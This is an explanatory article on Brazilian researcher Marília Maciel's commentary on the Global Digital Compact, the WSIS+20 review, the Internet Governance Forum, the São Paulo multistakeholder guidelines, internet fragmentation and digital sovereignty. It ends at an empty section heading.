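# Marília Maciel on the UN's digital processes: the Global Digital Compact, the WSIS+20 review and the Internet Governance Forum

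## Who Marília Maciel is and what the three UN processes do

Marília Maciel is a Brazilian researcher who works on internet governance. She is Director of Digital Trade and Economic Security at DiploFoundation (Diplo), a non-profit that trains diplomats and studies digital policy. Much of her commentary concerns three UN processes. The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in 2003 and 2005, and the General Assembly reviews its results every ten years. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual meeting that came out of that summit. The Global Digital Compact (GDC) is a non-binding 2024 agreement on digital cooperation and AI. Governments negotiate the WSIS and GDC texts. At the IGF, governments are one of several groups taking part, and no binding decisions are made.

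### Career

Maciel came to the field through law. She held a research grant to study taxation and electronic commerce at the Federal University of Pernambuco, where she graduated in 2005. Before joining Diplo, she was a researcher and coordinator at the Center for Technology and Society of the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro. She also represented non-commercial users on the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization, according to *Marília Maciel*, her biography on Digital Watch, a policy observatory to which she contributes. The council works on policy for domain endings such as .com within ICANN, the private non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

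From 2011 to 2012, Maciel belonged to a working group on improvements to the IGF, so she writes about the forum as someone who took part in its reform. The group worked under the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the UN body that follows up WSIS. The IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) lists the group's recommendations among the things that informed planning for the 2025 meeting. In 2014, Maciel also served on the executive committee of NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo on the future of internet governance.

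Maciel's doctorate, from the University of Bordeaux Montaigne, is in information and communication sciences. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Marília Maciel*, an older biography, lists her doctoral subject as the securitisation of cyberspace. Securitising an issue means presenting it as a security threat to justify exceptional measures with little debate. Her subject had changed to the securitisation of trade policy by the time of the e-Governance Conference's *Marília Maciel* (2022).

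Maciel's record on the three processes consists mainly of signed essays and remarks in session transcripts. It also includes some teaching and webinar slides on data and trade, such as those in *Shaping the Global Data Economy* (Maciel, 2026). It does not include Diplo's unsigned web pages or her colleagues' analyses. Because she represents Diplo at various meetings, a remark counts as personal only where she said she was speaking or writing for herself.

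### WSIS and the dispute over who should lead

Maciel (2025), in *Contemporary Trends in Digital (Trade) Governance and Rulemaking*, traces the underlying tension to the 1990s, when capital and digital technology spread across borders while legal and political systems stayed tied to territory. She says the response at the time, led by the United States, was to remove barriers to the movement of goods, capital and technology.

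By December 2003, when governments met in Geneva for the first phase of WSIS, many were no longer content with how the internet was run. ICANN managed the domain name system under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, and engineers, companies and non-profit bodies ran the network from day to day. Some governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take charge of internet policy, while the United States and much of the industry wanted the private sector to keep leading. The Geneva meeting agreed on a set of principles and on "action lines", broad goals for digital development. But according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, an essay on the history and outcome of the process, it left open how to pay for closing the digital divide and how to govern the internet.

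The two camps stood for what people in the field now call the multilateral and the multistakeholder approach. In a multilateral process, only governments decide, though they may consult others. In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, civil society, technical bodies and academics all help shape the result. The multilateral approach appeals to poorer countries because states are formally equal in the UN but far from equal in the technology industry. According to Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), members of the G77, the bloc of developing countries, were still objecting in 2025 that governments and industry in the Global North increasingly shape decisions that affect developing countries. But most of the people who build and operate the network do not work for governments, and defenders of the multistakeholder approach fear what states would do with exclusive control.

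To get past the deadlock, the UN Secretary-General appointed a Working Group on Internet Governance, which reported before the second phase of the summit, in Tunis in November 2005. The group proposed a discussion forum open to all but did not settle what role governments should play. The summit's closing document, the Tunis Agenda, adopted the forum proposal. It defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", on the shared principles, rules and procedures that shape the internet, but it did not specify those roles. It also provided for "enhanced cooperation", which governments unhappy with the existing arrangement have since read as a promise of a larger role for themselves.

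Two CSTD working groups later tried to make enhanced cooperation concrete, but according to CircleID's essay they produced only two controversial reports. The Digital Solidarity Fund, the voluntary scheme that came out of the dispute over money, had ended by 2009. One plausible reason the forum survived is that neither camp had to give up much. Supporters of an intergovernmental body could raise the matter there, in a UN venue that had no power to impose one on their opponents.

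WSIS today is a framework rather than an organisation. Payne and McDonald (2026) write in *Twenty Years On* that UN agencies share out the action lines, the CSTD oversees the follow-up, and the General Assembly periodically negotiates a review. Others may submit comments and attend consultations, but governments settle the text. A review cannot bind a state, but it can direct the work of UN agencies, give critics a text to cite against a government that departs from it, and renew or end the IGF's mandate.

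### How the IGF works

The Tunis Agenda described the future forum as multilateral, multistakeholder, democratic and transparent, which included a term favoured by each camp. Under its twelve-part mandate, the IGF is to discuss public policy on the internet, connect bodies whose work overlaps, help developing countries take part, and identify emerging issues and "where appropriate, make recommendations". It does not adopt resolutions or treaties. *About the Internet Governance Forum*, the IGF secretariat's guide, says the forum's value lies in informing those who have the power to decide.

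Anyone can attend the forum for free. The nearest thing to a governing body is the Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 40 people whom the Secretary-General appoints from governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic communities. They advise on the programme but have no say over policy. Since 2022 a smaller Leadership Panel, also appointed by the Secretary-General, has been responsible for taking the forum's ideas to decision-making bodies. Between annual meetings, volunteers work on particular subjects in "dynamic coalitions" and policy networks. By February 2026 the secretariat recognised more than 178 national, regional and youth forums that follow the same model.

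Until recently the forum had only a temporary mandate. The first ran for five years, and the General Assembly renewed it for another five in 2010 and for ten in 2015. The forum's existence was therefore due to be reconsidered at the twenty-year review.

### The Global Digital Compact

The GDC began in a different part of the UN, with a proposal by Secretary-General António Guterres in a 2021 report on the future of international cooperation. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* describes the steps that followed. The Secretary-General's technology office accepted written contributions from anyone until April 2023. The co-facilitators, the UN ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden, held eight thematic discussions between March and June 2023. Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's that October, and the co-facilitators issued a first full draft in April 2024. Governments then went through it in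 a series of readings in New York, while other groups had separate consultations. The General Assembly adopted the final text on 22 September 2024, according to a late draft of the WSIS review (United Nations, 2025). So the GDC is multilateral in the sense given above, despite the consultations that preceded it.

The first draft of the GDC had five objectives: closing digital divides, widening access to the digital economy, making digital space safe and open, governing data, and governing AI and other emerging technologies. The GDC commits governments politically but not legally. In practice, it has mostly created new forums for discussion and study, including a scientific panel on AI, a global dialogue on AI, and a CSTD working group on data governance.

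The compact was at first something of a threat to the IGF. In May 2023 Guterres suggested an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the compact, and the forum's proposed tasks overlapped a good deal with the IGF's. The April 2024 draft relied largely on existing UN bodies for the follow-up and called the IGF a "key" platform for internet governance. The adopted text called it the "primary" multistakeholder platform.

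The three processes then ran into one another within about fifteen months:

- **22 September 2024:** the General Assembly adopts the GDC.
- **23–27 June 2025:** the IGF holds its twentieth annual meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, with over 9,000 participants, in the last year of its ten-year mandate.
- **17 December 2025:** the General Assembly concludes the twenty-year review of WSIS, known as WSIS+20.

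### What WSIS+20 decided

The review came close to failing. Governments began the final talks behind closed doors on 9 December 2025, and within three days they had disputed most of the 127 paragraphs. The United States said it could not support the text. The president of the General Assembly produced a last compromise overnight, and governments adopted it by consensus. CircleID's essay calls the compromise the least that adversaries could agree on. Several states, including the United States, Russia and Iran, distanced themselves from parts of the text.

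The main decision, in paragraph 99 of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), is that the IGF "shall be made a permanent forum of the United Nations". The Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) continues to host its secretariat. The forum must now report to the CSTD each year on its improvement. The Assembly also called on UN bodies to take the results of the forum's meetings into account, but did not oblige them to act on those results.

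The same negotiation revived the old dispute about governments. Russia and some governments of the Global South wanted a governmental track inside the IGF with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF refused because such a track would have changed the nature of the forum. Under the compromise in paragraph 101, the IGF is to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Global Partners Digital, a digital rights campaign group, expects its meaning to depend on how the IGF carries it out. That seems right, because the wording could describe either a harmless extra session or the first step towards the track Russia wanted.

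On other issues, the Assembly mostly restated earlier positions. It reaffirmed the Tunis definition and the multistakeholder character of internet governance, and took note of the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, a set of procedures from a second NETmundial conference in 2024. The G77 had asked for a new mechanism to finance digital development but instead got an internal task force at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Assembly will review the GDC in 2027 and WSIS again in 2035.

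Payne and McDonald, who both work for Global Partners Digital, call the result on internet governance a defensive success because it resisted attempts to centralise authority among governments. The CircleID essay goes further and argues that the multistakeholder approach is stronger than before. It bases this partly on the text's 51 references to stakeholders, compared with 22 in the Tunis Agenda and 19 in the 2015 review. That count is weak evidence, because the governments that approved the text had kept every other stakeholder out of the room. Payne and McDonald's defensive reading fits the facts better.

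The Assembly made the IGF permanent, so the forum no longer depends on a vote every ten years, but it did not settle how to fund the secretariat. DESA manages a trust fund of voluntary contributions from governments, companies and technical organisations. The fund covers staff and the travel of advisers from developing countries, while each host country pays most of the costs of the annual meeting. The Assembly referred to "appropriate staffing and resources" and invited the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable source of funding during its eightieth session, which ended in September 2026.

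### The IGF in 2026

In the forum's first year as a permanent body, DESA gathered experts in New York on 14 and 15 April to discuss how to carry out the new mandate, according to UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026). Social Web Foundation's *Shaping What Comes Next* (2026), a participant's account, stresses that the result was not predetermined and that further consultations would follow. The advisory group met in Nairobi in late June. According to the IGF's published summary (2026), members strongly supported a Government Dialogue provided it stays fully within the multistakeholder model, and they asked for a clear definition of its purpose. They also agreed to try out "Policy Labs", a more interactive session format, and launched policy networks on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure. Internet fragmentation, which had its own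 network in earlier years, is not among the four titles.

AI has also had some influence on the forum's identity. Kenya, the host, proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence", but the advisory group preferred a wording that included the internet. The annual meeting is due to take place in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026 under the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence: Our Shared Responsibility". The APC (2026), a civil society network that takes part every year, reports an expected attendance of over 9,000, about the same as in Lillestrøm. The IGF (2026) programme has 359 sessions, up from about 260 the year before.

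Attendance has held up, but it is harder to say whether the forum matters more than it did, and its own supporters are cautious. Anriette Esterhuysen and Concettina Cassa, writing in July in CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, call permanence "only the beginning". They want stronger links to policymaking bodies but would keep the IGF free of negotiation.

It is unclear whether Guterres submitted a funding proposal before the eightieth session closed. The secretariat's guide, updated after the WSIS+20 decision, still describes the secretariat as a project outside the UN's regular budget. A statement of the IGF (2026) trust fund shows about $3.2 million available at the end of 2025, after a period in which income exceeded spending by about $616,000, so the forum is not about to run out of money. But donors can stop giving, and the United States has since withdrawn from DESA, the department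 that administers the forum. Payne and McDonald expect the withdrawal to affect funding.

The regular budget is not an obviously safer source of funding either. In CircleID's *The First Casualty*, Muhammad Shabbir says it fell by about $270 million between 2025 and 2026, with the loss of roughly 2,900 posts. In October Guterres proposed a further cut of 1.2 per cent for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Shabbir is concerned about what gets cut first when money is short. Early in 2026 the UN's Geneva office moved to withdraw captioning and sign language from the March sessions of two human rights bodies, including the committee on the rights of persons with disabilities. It restored the funding only after public complaints, 20 days before the sessions were due to open.

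## How non-governmental groups should take part in UN negotiations

Governments alone settled the GDC and WSIS+20 texts, so other groups could influence the texts only through consultations. Two conferences in São Paulo were meant to set a standard for running such consultations well. Participants agreed on principles at NETmundial in 2014, where Maciel helped draft the outcome, and on procedures at NETmundial+10 in 2024. Maciel likes the procedures but thinks diplomats will not use them unless there is a much shorter version.

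### From principles to procedures

NETmundial followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. In a 2021 talk, Maciel said the disclosures called the leadership of developed countries into question and gave countries like Brazil room to lead. The talk is transcribed in CGI.br's *Seminário Internacional de Governança da Internet* (2021). CGI.br is the committee of officials, companies, academics and civil society that steers internet policy in Brazil.

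Around ten declarations of internet principles already existed by then, but each covered one region or came from one kind of stakeholder. NETmundial then produced a global text that all the groups had worked on. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor emeritus at the University of Aarhus, gave this history at a workshop in May 2025, transcribed in *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2025) by EuroDIG, the European counterpart of the IGF. In 2021 Maciel called the NETmundial text perhaps the most representative product of a truly multistakeholder discussion of internet policy, more so than the WSIS documents.

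Ten of the NETmundial principles concern process. They say internet governance should be multistakeholder, open and consensus-driven, transparent, accountable, inclusive and equitable, distributed, collaborative and agile, with meaningful participation and low barriers to entry. The multistakeholder principle adds that roles should be "interpreted in a flexible manner with reference to the issue under discussion". This makes the Tunis phrase "in their respective roles" less rigid, which matters because a government can read that phrase as a reason to keep everyone else out of public policy.

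The principles left open how to run a process that meets them, and some governments thought it enough to consult and then decide. NETmundial+10's *Final Report* (2024) contains the second conference's answer. After 154 written submissions and two days of debate among more than 700 people, in the room and online, participants adopted the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which consist of 13 general guidelines and 12 process steps. The first guideline deals with differences of power between participants, and the guidelines also cover human rights, linguistic diversity and settling conflicts, among other topics. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official on the conference's executive committee, said at the EuroDIG workshop that the drafters discussed at length whether to name big technology companies and the global North and South, but named none of them.

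The guidelines bind nobody. The drafters expected the wording to change and proposed the IGF as its caretaker.

### The twelve steps and the two UN consultations

In steps 1 and 2, the organisers define the issue and identify everyone it affects. Step 1 was easy for WSIS+20. As Jordan Carter of auDA, which runs Australia's .au domain, pointed out at the workshop, the review covered the whole WSIS system. For step 2, the General Assembly's March 2025 resolution on how to conduct the review was inclusive on paper, providing for "informal interactive consultations" with all relevant stakeholders to collect their views for the negotiation.

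In steps 3 to 6, which cover the discussion itself, organisers engage people throughout, give them full information, make participation equitable and facilitate real dialogue. In *The WSIS+20 Review*, Betancourt and Esterhuysen of APC say that speakers instead tend to get two minutes each, one after another, with most governments absent from the room. They credit the GDC's organisers with "huge efforts", but say that many, if not most, non-governmental participants felt the GDC consultations were not interactive or inclusive enough. They attribute this to the GDC being a multilateral process with other people's input added on.

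In April 2025 the CSTD negotiated a resolution on progress since WSIS without giving the draft to registered non-governmental participants. After civil society complained, the secretariat emailed it to those in the room. Equitable participation also requires money for travel and interpretation. Carter wanted introductory material for people new to a subject. Maciel had raised the language problem in 2021. Her research on training in Africa had found that courses were in English and very rarely in French, while many people there speak local languages. She proposed training community leaders to teach others, starting from problems people have.

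In steps 7 to 10, organisers draft a text from the dialogue, report how they treated each comment and why, make decisions with the stakeholders, and submit the result to the wider community, which must have a way to respond if it objects. Reporting was poor in the GDC process. Carter said that outsiders could not see how the decision-makers had interpreted the inputs or how the inputs had shaped the outcome.

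Wout de Natris, who coordinates an IGF coalition on internet standards and security, had a happier experience. He spoke twice in New York, for two minutes each time, without knowing what would come of it. He later found the IGF's dynamic coalitions mentioned repeatedly in official documents. "And it worked, but don't ask me how," he told the workshop. His experience suggests that contributions to an opaque consultation can still have influence. But without a record of how officials used his remarks, he cannot know whether they made the difference, and others cannot learn from his success.

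In May 2025, Kleinwächter criticised WSIS+20 for having no procedure to connect its two tracks. Two co-facilitators chaired the negotiation among governments, while the president of the General Assembly convened the consultation with everyone else. To address this, the organisers later set up an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board and held satellite consultations. Global Partners Digital (2025) thinks these made the exchange more connected, but wants clearer selection criteria and more transparency if the UN uses them again. DESA also put marked-up drafts from the European Union and the G77 online, so outsiders could see who wanted which change. None of these measures continued into the last week, when governments negotiated behind closed doors. WSIS+20 had no equivalent of steps 9 and 10.

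Steps 11 and 12 cover implementation, accountability, monitoring and adjustment. The UN General Assembly did rather more on these steps. It asked the UN agencies in charge of the WSIS action lines to draw up road maps, with possible targets and indicators, and to report on them to the CSTD in 2027. But these duties fall on agencies, not governments. Switzerland had proposed a multistakeholder steering group to work alongside the UN's inter-agency group on the information society. The Assembly instead invited more UN bodies to join the inter-agency group.

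Lea Kaspar, who runs Global Partners Digital, argued at the workshop that what organisers learn in steps 1 and 2 should change how they carry out the other ten, and that the text makes no allowance for this. There is time for several rounds of public comment on a global compact but not during a cyberattack, and not everyone should be in the room when officials discuss an unrepaired vulnerability. The drafters wrote that no one size fits all, and step 12, the last, provides for adapting a process in response to feedback. But organisers need to know at the start which steps to shorten.

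### Maciel's objection: too long, and not a UN text

Maciel spoke from the floor at the same workshop, on 14 May 2025, in a personal capacity. She had not attended the 2024 conference and described herself as an outsider to it. She called the São Paulo guidelines "a very good document but also a very long document". She recalled that the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group she had worked with that proposed norms of conduct for cyberspace, had also written a long final report, so it produced a one-page version with a paragraph and a drawing for each norm. She wanted a similar short version of the São Paulo guidelines.

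Maciel described a meeting two weeks earlier, where a new CSTD working group on data governance discussed its terms of reference, among other things. Switzerland and Canada wanted these to cite the São Paulo Guidelines. Other governments, which Maciel did not name, refused, saying that they did not know what was in the guidelines and that the UN had not approved them.

A one-page summary would deal with the first objection. It might also show whether the objection was sincere, since Cancio says translations into all six official UN languages already existed. The second objection is harder to meet. Supporters value the guidelines because people from every group wrote them, but a text in a UN negotiation gets its standing from the agreement of states. However well drafted, a multistakeholder text therefore needs some governments to introduce it and the rest not to block it. And if UN bodies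 will cite only what the UN has already approved, there is no obvious way for an outside text to be cited for the first time.

Maciel also asked Cancio whether a toolkit for applying the guidelines could be ready before the IGF that June, so that organisers could use it while they were still planning their meetings. The workshop overran before he could reply. He had said earlier that Switzerland was testing the guidelines on its own national IGF, which draws 200 to 300 people, and planned to publish guidance that others could copy. A toolkit could also meet Kaspar's request for more detail. Her request is compatible with Maciel's for less text, because the organiser of a consultation needs a manual, while a delegate deciding whether to cite the guidelines needs a single page. Maciel also asked for the guidelines to be taken into trade negotiations, where officials often know nothing about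 them.

### Who should have the last word

In her 2021 talk, Maciel said that non-governmental groups' legitimacy in these discussions comes from the experience and resources they bring, not from formal authority. She described each participant as holding one piece of a puzzle. She also pointed out that by the time governments formally took up internet governance at WSIS, companies had been doing business online for years and had already made some of the rules.

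But she thought the main choice was now between forums open to all countries and groups and small, often elite ones, rather than between multilateral and multistakeholder bodies. Her examples of small forums were a proposed technology alliance of ten or twelve like-minded countries and a body on data flows, cybersecurity and AI that companies had proposed to the G7. Developing countries would have little or no place in either. She partly blamed existing institutions for this shift. The IGF had promoted debate well but had never given richer and poorer countries a place to work towards decisions, so governments looked for one elsewhere. She said a UN proposal for a stronger IGF was very good but had come ten years late.

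Laura DeNardis, an internet governance scholar who spoke at the same event, was less hopeful about forums in general. She replied that they have some soft influence, but that the real governing of the internet happens in practice while people talk, and that private companies hold most of the power. She still thought forums were worth the investment as a way to balance the power of governments and companies.

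The G77's marked-up copy of UN DESA's *Zero Draft*, the first draft of the WSIS+20 text, contains a case for letting states decide, based on sovereign equality. Under this argument, all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance and should develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". The G77 complained that others had "blocked" enhanced cooperation for twenty years. It wanted a partnership of governments "supported by" the other groups, and it wanted to change the draft's description of multistakeholder participation from "crucial" to "important".

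This position has a serious argument behind it, because states are formally equal in the UN, while in an open consultation the organisations that can afford staff and travel will usually be heard most. The first São Paulo guideline more or less reflects this problem by including differences of power. But equality among states does little for people whose own government ignores them, and a government can consult widely without giving up its vote. A member of the G77 could accept the first eight São Paulo steps without going against its own principles. The conflict is over steps 9 and 10, which would give non-governmental participants a share in the decision and a way to object to it.

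### What the UN has done with the guidelines

The WSIS+20 text's wording on the guidelines closely follows that position. The European Union's marked-up *Zero Draft* would have had governments "reaffirm" the guidelines for "collaboration, consensus-building and decision-making". The adopted version drops decision-making, and governments "take note" of guidelines for "collaboration and consensus-building". In UN usage, "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The Assembly also repeated that stakeholders take part "in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities", without NETmundial's call for flexibility. The text still describes multistakeholder participation as "crucial", so the G77 did not get everything it wanted either.

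A delegate who wants to cite the guidelines can now point to a General Assembly resolution that mentions them, which weakens one of the objections that Maciel reported. But the resolution only "takes note" of them, so Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, goes too far in seeing the reference to NETmundial and the guidelines as part of a solid foundation for better collaboration.

The membership of the working group where she heard those objections is closer to the São Paulo guidelines than either the GDC or WSIS+20 was. According to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, the group has 27 state and 27 non-state members, and others may attend. It is to report to the General Assembly and may make recommendations on principles of data governance, interoperability between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and safe data flows across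 borders.

Maciel has followed the group since, and moderated a public discussion with several of its members in September 2025. The group split its work into four tracks, one for each subject. Gurumurthy (2026) argued in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work* that it needed to join them up again. A public consultation ran until the end of January 2026, and the group then began drafting its progress report. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data has quoted from a first draft. The group was still preparing the report when it met for the seventh time in September 2026, sixteen months after its first meeting, and it is unclear whether it has adopted a final version. It is not yet late, because the deadline is the Assembly's eighty-first session, which runs until September 2027.

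At EuroDIG, Cancio warned that "a weak process leads to weak results". The record so far does not support this well. Governments finished WSIS+20 in a closed room and made the IGF permanent, while NETmundial+10 had asked only for a renewal of at least ten years. The data group, which has equal numbers from governments and non-governmental groups, has so far produced a draft. The comparison is rough because data governance is a newer subject for the UN and the two bodies had different tasks. Cancio was also thinking of ownership, meaning whether people outside government will support a text and help carry it out. It is too early to tell for either process.

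## Internet fragmentation and digital sovereignty

Maciel works on trade and economic security, which the IGF has mostly not discussed. Paragraph 29(c) of the GDC gave her an opportunity to introduce the subject. In it, governments undertake to "promote international cooperation among all stakeholders to prevent, identify and address risks" of internet fragmentation in good time. Fragmentation is the splitting of the internet into parts that differ or do not work together.

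In the Global Digital Compact, governments agree to encourage cooperation against internet fragmentation, but they do not agree to stop causing it. The commitment also has no definition or measure that anyone could use to hold them to it. Their commitment in paragraph 29(d) to refrain from internet shutdowns is much firmer.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

The Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation (PNIF), a working group that the IGF set up in 2022, took on most of the work of making 29(c) more concrete. According to the IGF's *Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation Output report* (2024), PNIF participants stayed out of the GDC negotiation because they thought it was too late to contribute anything meaningful, and waited for the final text. They then made 29(c) their main subject. The IGF's *Summary of the discussion* (2025) for 11 June recounts that their 2024 report proposed a way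 to monitor progress on 29(c) before the UN reviews the compact in 2027.

The IGF's Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation gave up on defining fragmentation because the arguments over what counted never ended. Instead it offers three categories, so that people can say which kind they mean. Wim Degezelle, the network's consultant, explained them at a session in Lillestrøm on 27 June 2025 (IGF captions, *Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation (PNIF)*, 2025). The user experience is fragmented when people in different places cannot reach the same online services or content. Governance is fragmented when too many bodies discuss the internet in parallel without talking to each other. The technical layer would be fragmented if networks could no longer all exchange data with one another.

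The network treats laws, political decisions and commercial developments as influences on all three, and accepts that some fragmentation is harmless. The categories also affect each other. At a meeting that September, recorded in another IGF *Summary of the discussion* (2025), Peter Koch of DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, singled out the blocking of domain names or network addresses to deal with unwanted content. Such blocking can damage the technical layer even when a government only wants to change what its users see.

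### Maciel's case for adding the economy

Maciel spoke at the June session by video link. She argued that governments had changed their reasons for reasserting borders online. Earlier they had wanted to protect individual rights and competition. Now, particularly in the developed countries that lead in digital technology, they wanted to strengthen the state. They were exploiting other countries' dependence on them while trying to depend less on others, even if this meant breaking up global production networks.

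She therefore asked the network to add a dimension for fragmentation of the digital economy, which happens when governments close markets and supply chains they had agreed to keep open. She also wanted it to count companies that use digital technology to make their own products, as well as individual end users. Finally, she asked it to pay special attention to developing countries, since many of the countries that others shut out as unreliable are in the Global South.

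She listed hardware, software, data, algorithms and model weights among the things such countries might lose. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's continuing help. A country that cannot get the weights or the chips has to rent access from abroad, which the supplier or its government can end.

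Maciel knew of little cooperation on any of this. The World Trade Organization, the OECD and a regulation tracker based in St. Gallen had studied parts of it separately. She thought companies held the main information needed, and suggested bringing them together in a dialogue modelled on an existing one in Geneva about responsible behaviour in cyberspace.

When Degezelle asked the panellists for something the network could finish by 1 November, Maciel said that the range of topics under fragmentation "may be a little bit paralyzing". She proposed asking the IGF community, perhaps by questionnaire, which risks were most serious, and working on only those in each cycle. This conflicts slightly with her wish to add a dimension. The network could do both by keeping a long list and picking from it, but some subjects would then have to wait. Michel Lambert of eQualitie, a Canadian group that builds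 tools against censorship, was already complaining on the same panel that the IGF neglected shutdowns.

### The Huawei phone

Maciel gave Huawei phones as an example of economic fragmentation. She said that people in Switzerland who own one cannot update it completely, and that friends of hers who were devoted to the brand were switching because Google no longer offered them updates or apps. She did not discuss the cause, a 2019 US export restriction that stopped Google from supplying its apps and services for new Huawei models. Huawei could still use Android's open-source core, but that was not enough because Google owns the app store and the background services that many other companies' apps rely on.

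The technical layer still works here, since the phone connects to any network and loads any web page. The owner loses apps, so the case more or less fits under user experience. But the network describes that category by where people are, and a Huawei owner and a Samsung owner sitting at the same table in Zurich may have different apps available. The category also leaves out others who are affected, such as the developer who has to build and maintain a second version of an app, or the firm that has issued Huawei phones to its staff.

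The example is therefore a strong argument for counting firms as users but a weaker one for adding a dimension, because the network could record the lost apps under user experience and the export restriction among the causes. A separate dimension would help mainly where end users haven't noticed anything yet, such as when a manufacturer can no longer buy a chip. But the further a case is from anyone's internet connection, the harder it is to explain why it is internet fragmentation and not an ordinary trade dispute. Maciel answered that split markets could produce regional internets even if the technical layer remained unified.

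### What the network did with her proposals

The IGF's *Discussion paper* (2025), which the network issued in August, included nearly all of her suggestions without naming her. It said that the network could study how states are reshaping the digital economy, include "intermediary users", look at access to model weights, send out a questionnaire and choose priorities for each cycle. It also used the phone example, but described phones that cannot be fully updated or reach key apps "in some regions", which loses part of the point because the restriction depended on who made the phone.

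Very little of this made it into the IGF's *Draft Recommendations arising from the 2025 PNIF cycle* (2025), published in October. The five recommendations call for inclusive discussions of digital sovereignty, closer work between policymakers and technical experts, more coordination among stakeholder groups, learning from existing cooperation across borders, and discussion of wider social issues in open settings like the IGF. None mentions supply chains, firms as users, developing countries' access to technology, or model weights.

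According to the IGF's *Summary of the discussion* (2025), William Drake also said at the network's meeting on 16 October that the recommendations were all about process. He added that more targeted ones, for example on digital sovereignty, might be harder to agree on. The network had planned to develop measurable indicators for 29(c), but the draft contains none.

The network accepted Maciel's points as observations but left them out of the advice it drafted. It is unclear whether the final *PNIF 2025 report* (2025) added any of them to its advice. The policy networks that the IGF launched for 2026 do not include one on fragmentation, so there is no obvious next cycle in which to raise the points again.

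### Autonomy rather than self-sufficiency

Maciel had already worked out the thinking behind these proposals in *Digital sovereignty*, an essay she wrote in a personal capacity in spring 2025. She defines sovereignty as a claim that a political community makes when it sees itself as able to act autonomously. By this definition, a company cannot be sovereign, even if it is more powerful than some states. Autonomy means being able to choose one's own course instead of merely reacting to outside pressure. She does not equate it with self-sufficiency, which she considers unrealistic in an interdependent digital economy.

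Maciel compares a society to an organism, which has to limit disturbance from outside but also needs some of it to adapt. A society likewise has to decide how much outside influence to accept, and for her, autonomy includes the freedom to change that decision later. On this view, autonomy is a matter of degree, and a country can have more of it without closing itself off.

Maciel then divides the recent history of digital sovereignty into three periods. In the first, during the US-led removal of trade barriers that began in the 1990s, liberals rejected the idea and associated it with backwardness, authoritarianism or protectionism. Russia and China were among the few that kept defending it. Maciel points out that the United States was meanwhile spending heavily on its own networks and technology, while other countries relied more on opening their markets and attracting foreign investment.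 Those countries gained cheaper technology but gave up some of their freedom to regulate.

In the second act, that bargain lost support because a few countries and companies were taking most of the gains and people's rights online were eroding. The European Union responded with laws on privacy, competition and online platforms. Maciel calls this liberalism with a social project, since it strengthened public authorities against the market to protect individuals. In the Global South, critics of "digital colonialism" also invoked sovereignty. Maciel prefers to speak of centre and periphery, because Europe too fears becoming a digital colony.

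The third act is neo-mercantilism, in which the economy serves the goals of the state. Maciel traces the change through the phrase "economic security". For liberals it meant stable conditions for free markets, and for social democrats a state able to protect the vulnerable. Neo-mercantilists treat it as nearly the same as national security. That opens trade policy to securitisation, the subject of her doctorate. As evidence, she cites the growing number of digital "emergencies" that US presidents have declared by executive order.

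She also argues that this is not simply an alliance between the US government and its technology companies, because the government sometimes overrides them. As an example, she noted that President Trump had so far upheld a Biden-era rule on exports of AI chips and model weights, which Nvidia, Microsoft and others had opposed. In May 2025, however, his administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

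Her main worry is that security bureaucracies will capture the demand for sovereignty. People who ask for more control over their data or infrastructure may end up giving power to officials who put geopolitical aims ahead of individual rights, social goals and the environment. To reduce this risk she makes four recommendations:

- Society should take part in making and supervising sovereignty policies, so that they benefit more than the state and a few favoured domestic companies.
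- Governments should separate economic security from national security, since the link is convincing in only a few cases, and should pursue economic security together.
- Countries should go on contesting inequality, but look for allies among developed countries that also want more autonomy.
- Governments should distinguish attacks on state sovereignty by digital means from dependence on foreign technology.

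Her example of the last of these is the lawsuit that Trump Media and the video platform Rumble brought in Florida against Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered the suspension of accounts in Brazil. She says a country has the right to resist that kind of pressure whether or not it has built its own infrastructure. The distinction is useful because otherwise only countries with large technology industries could claim to be sovereign.

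The first recommendation is the most important and the hardest to put into practice. Maciel expects capture where democracy is weakening, and governments there are the least likely to set up bodies that restrain them. Her three acts also distinguish motives more clearly than policies. For example, a rule that keeps data inside a country may both protect citizens from foreign companies and make it easier for their own police to watch them.

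European governments have since defined sovereignty much as she does. In the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), they describe it as the ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions, and say it "does not mean isolation or protectionism". But the first thing they want to strengthen to achieve it is economic security, which gives some support to her concern that Brussels was moving towards a more strategic and less individual idea of sovereignty.

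Maciel announced a second part of the essay, on what autonomy and sovereignty could mean at each layer of the internet, but it does not seem to have appeared. In Lillestrøm she touched on that subject when she described the openness she wanted to preserve, which consisted of interoperability, open standards, the flow of data and content, and open governance. She said openness is never all or nothing.

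### The dispute in Lillestrøm

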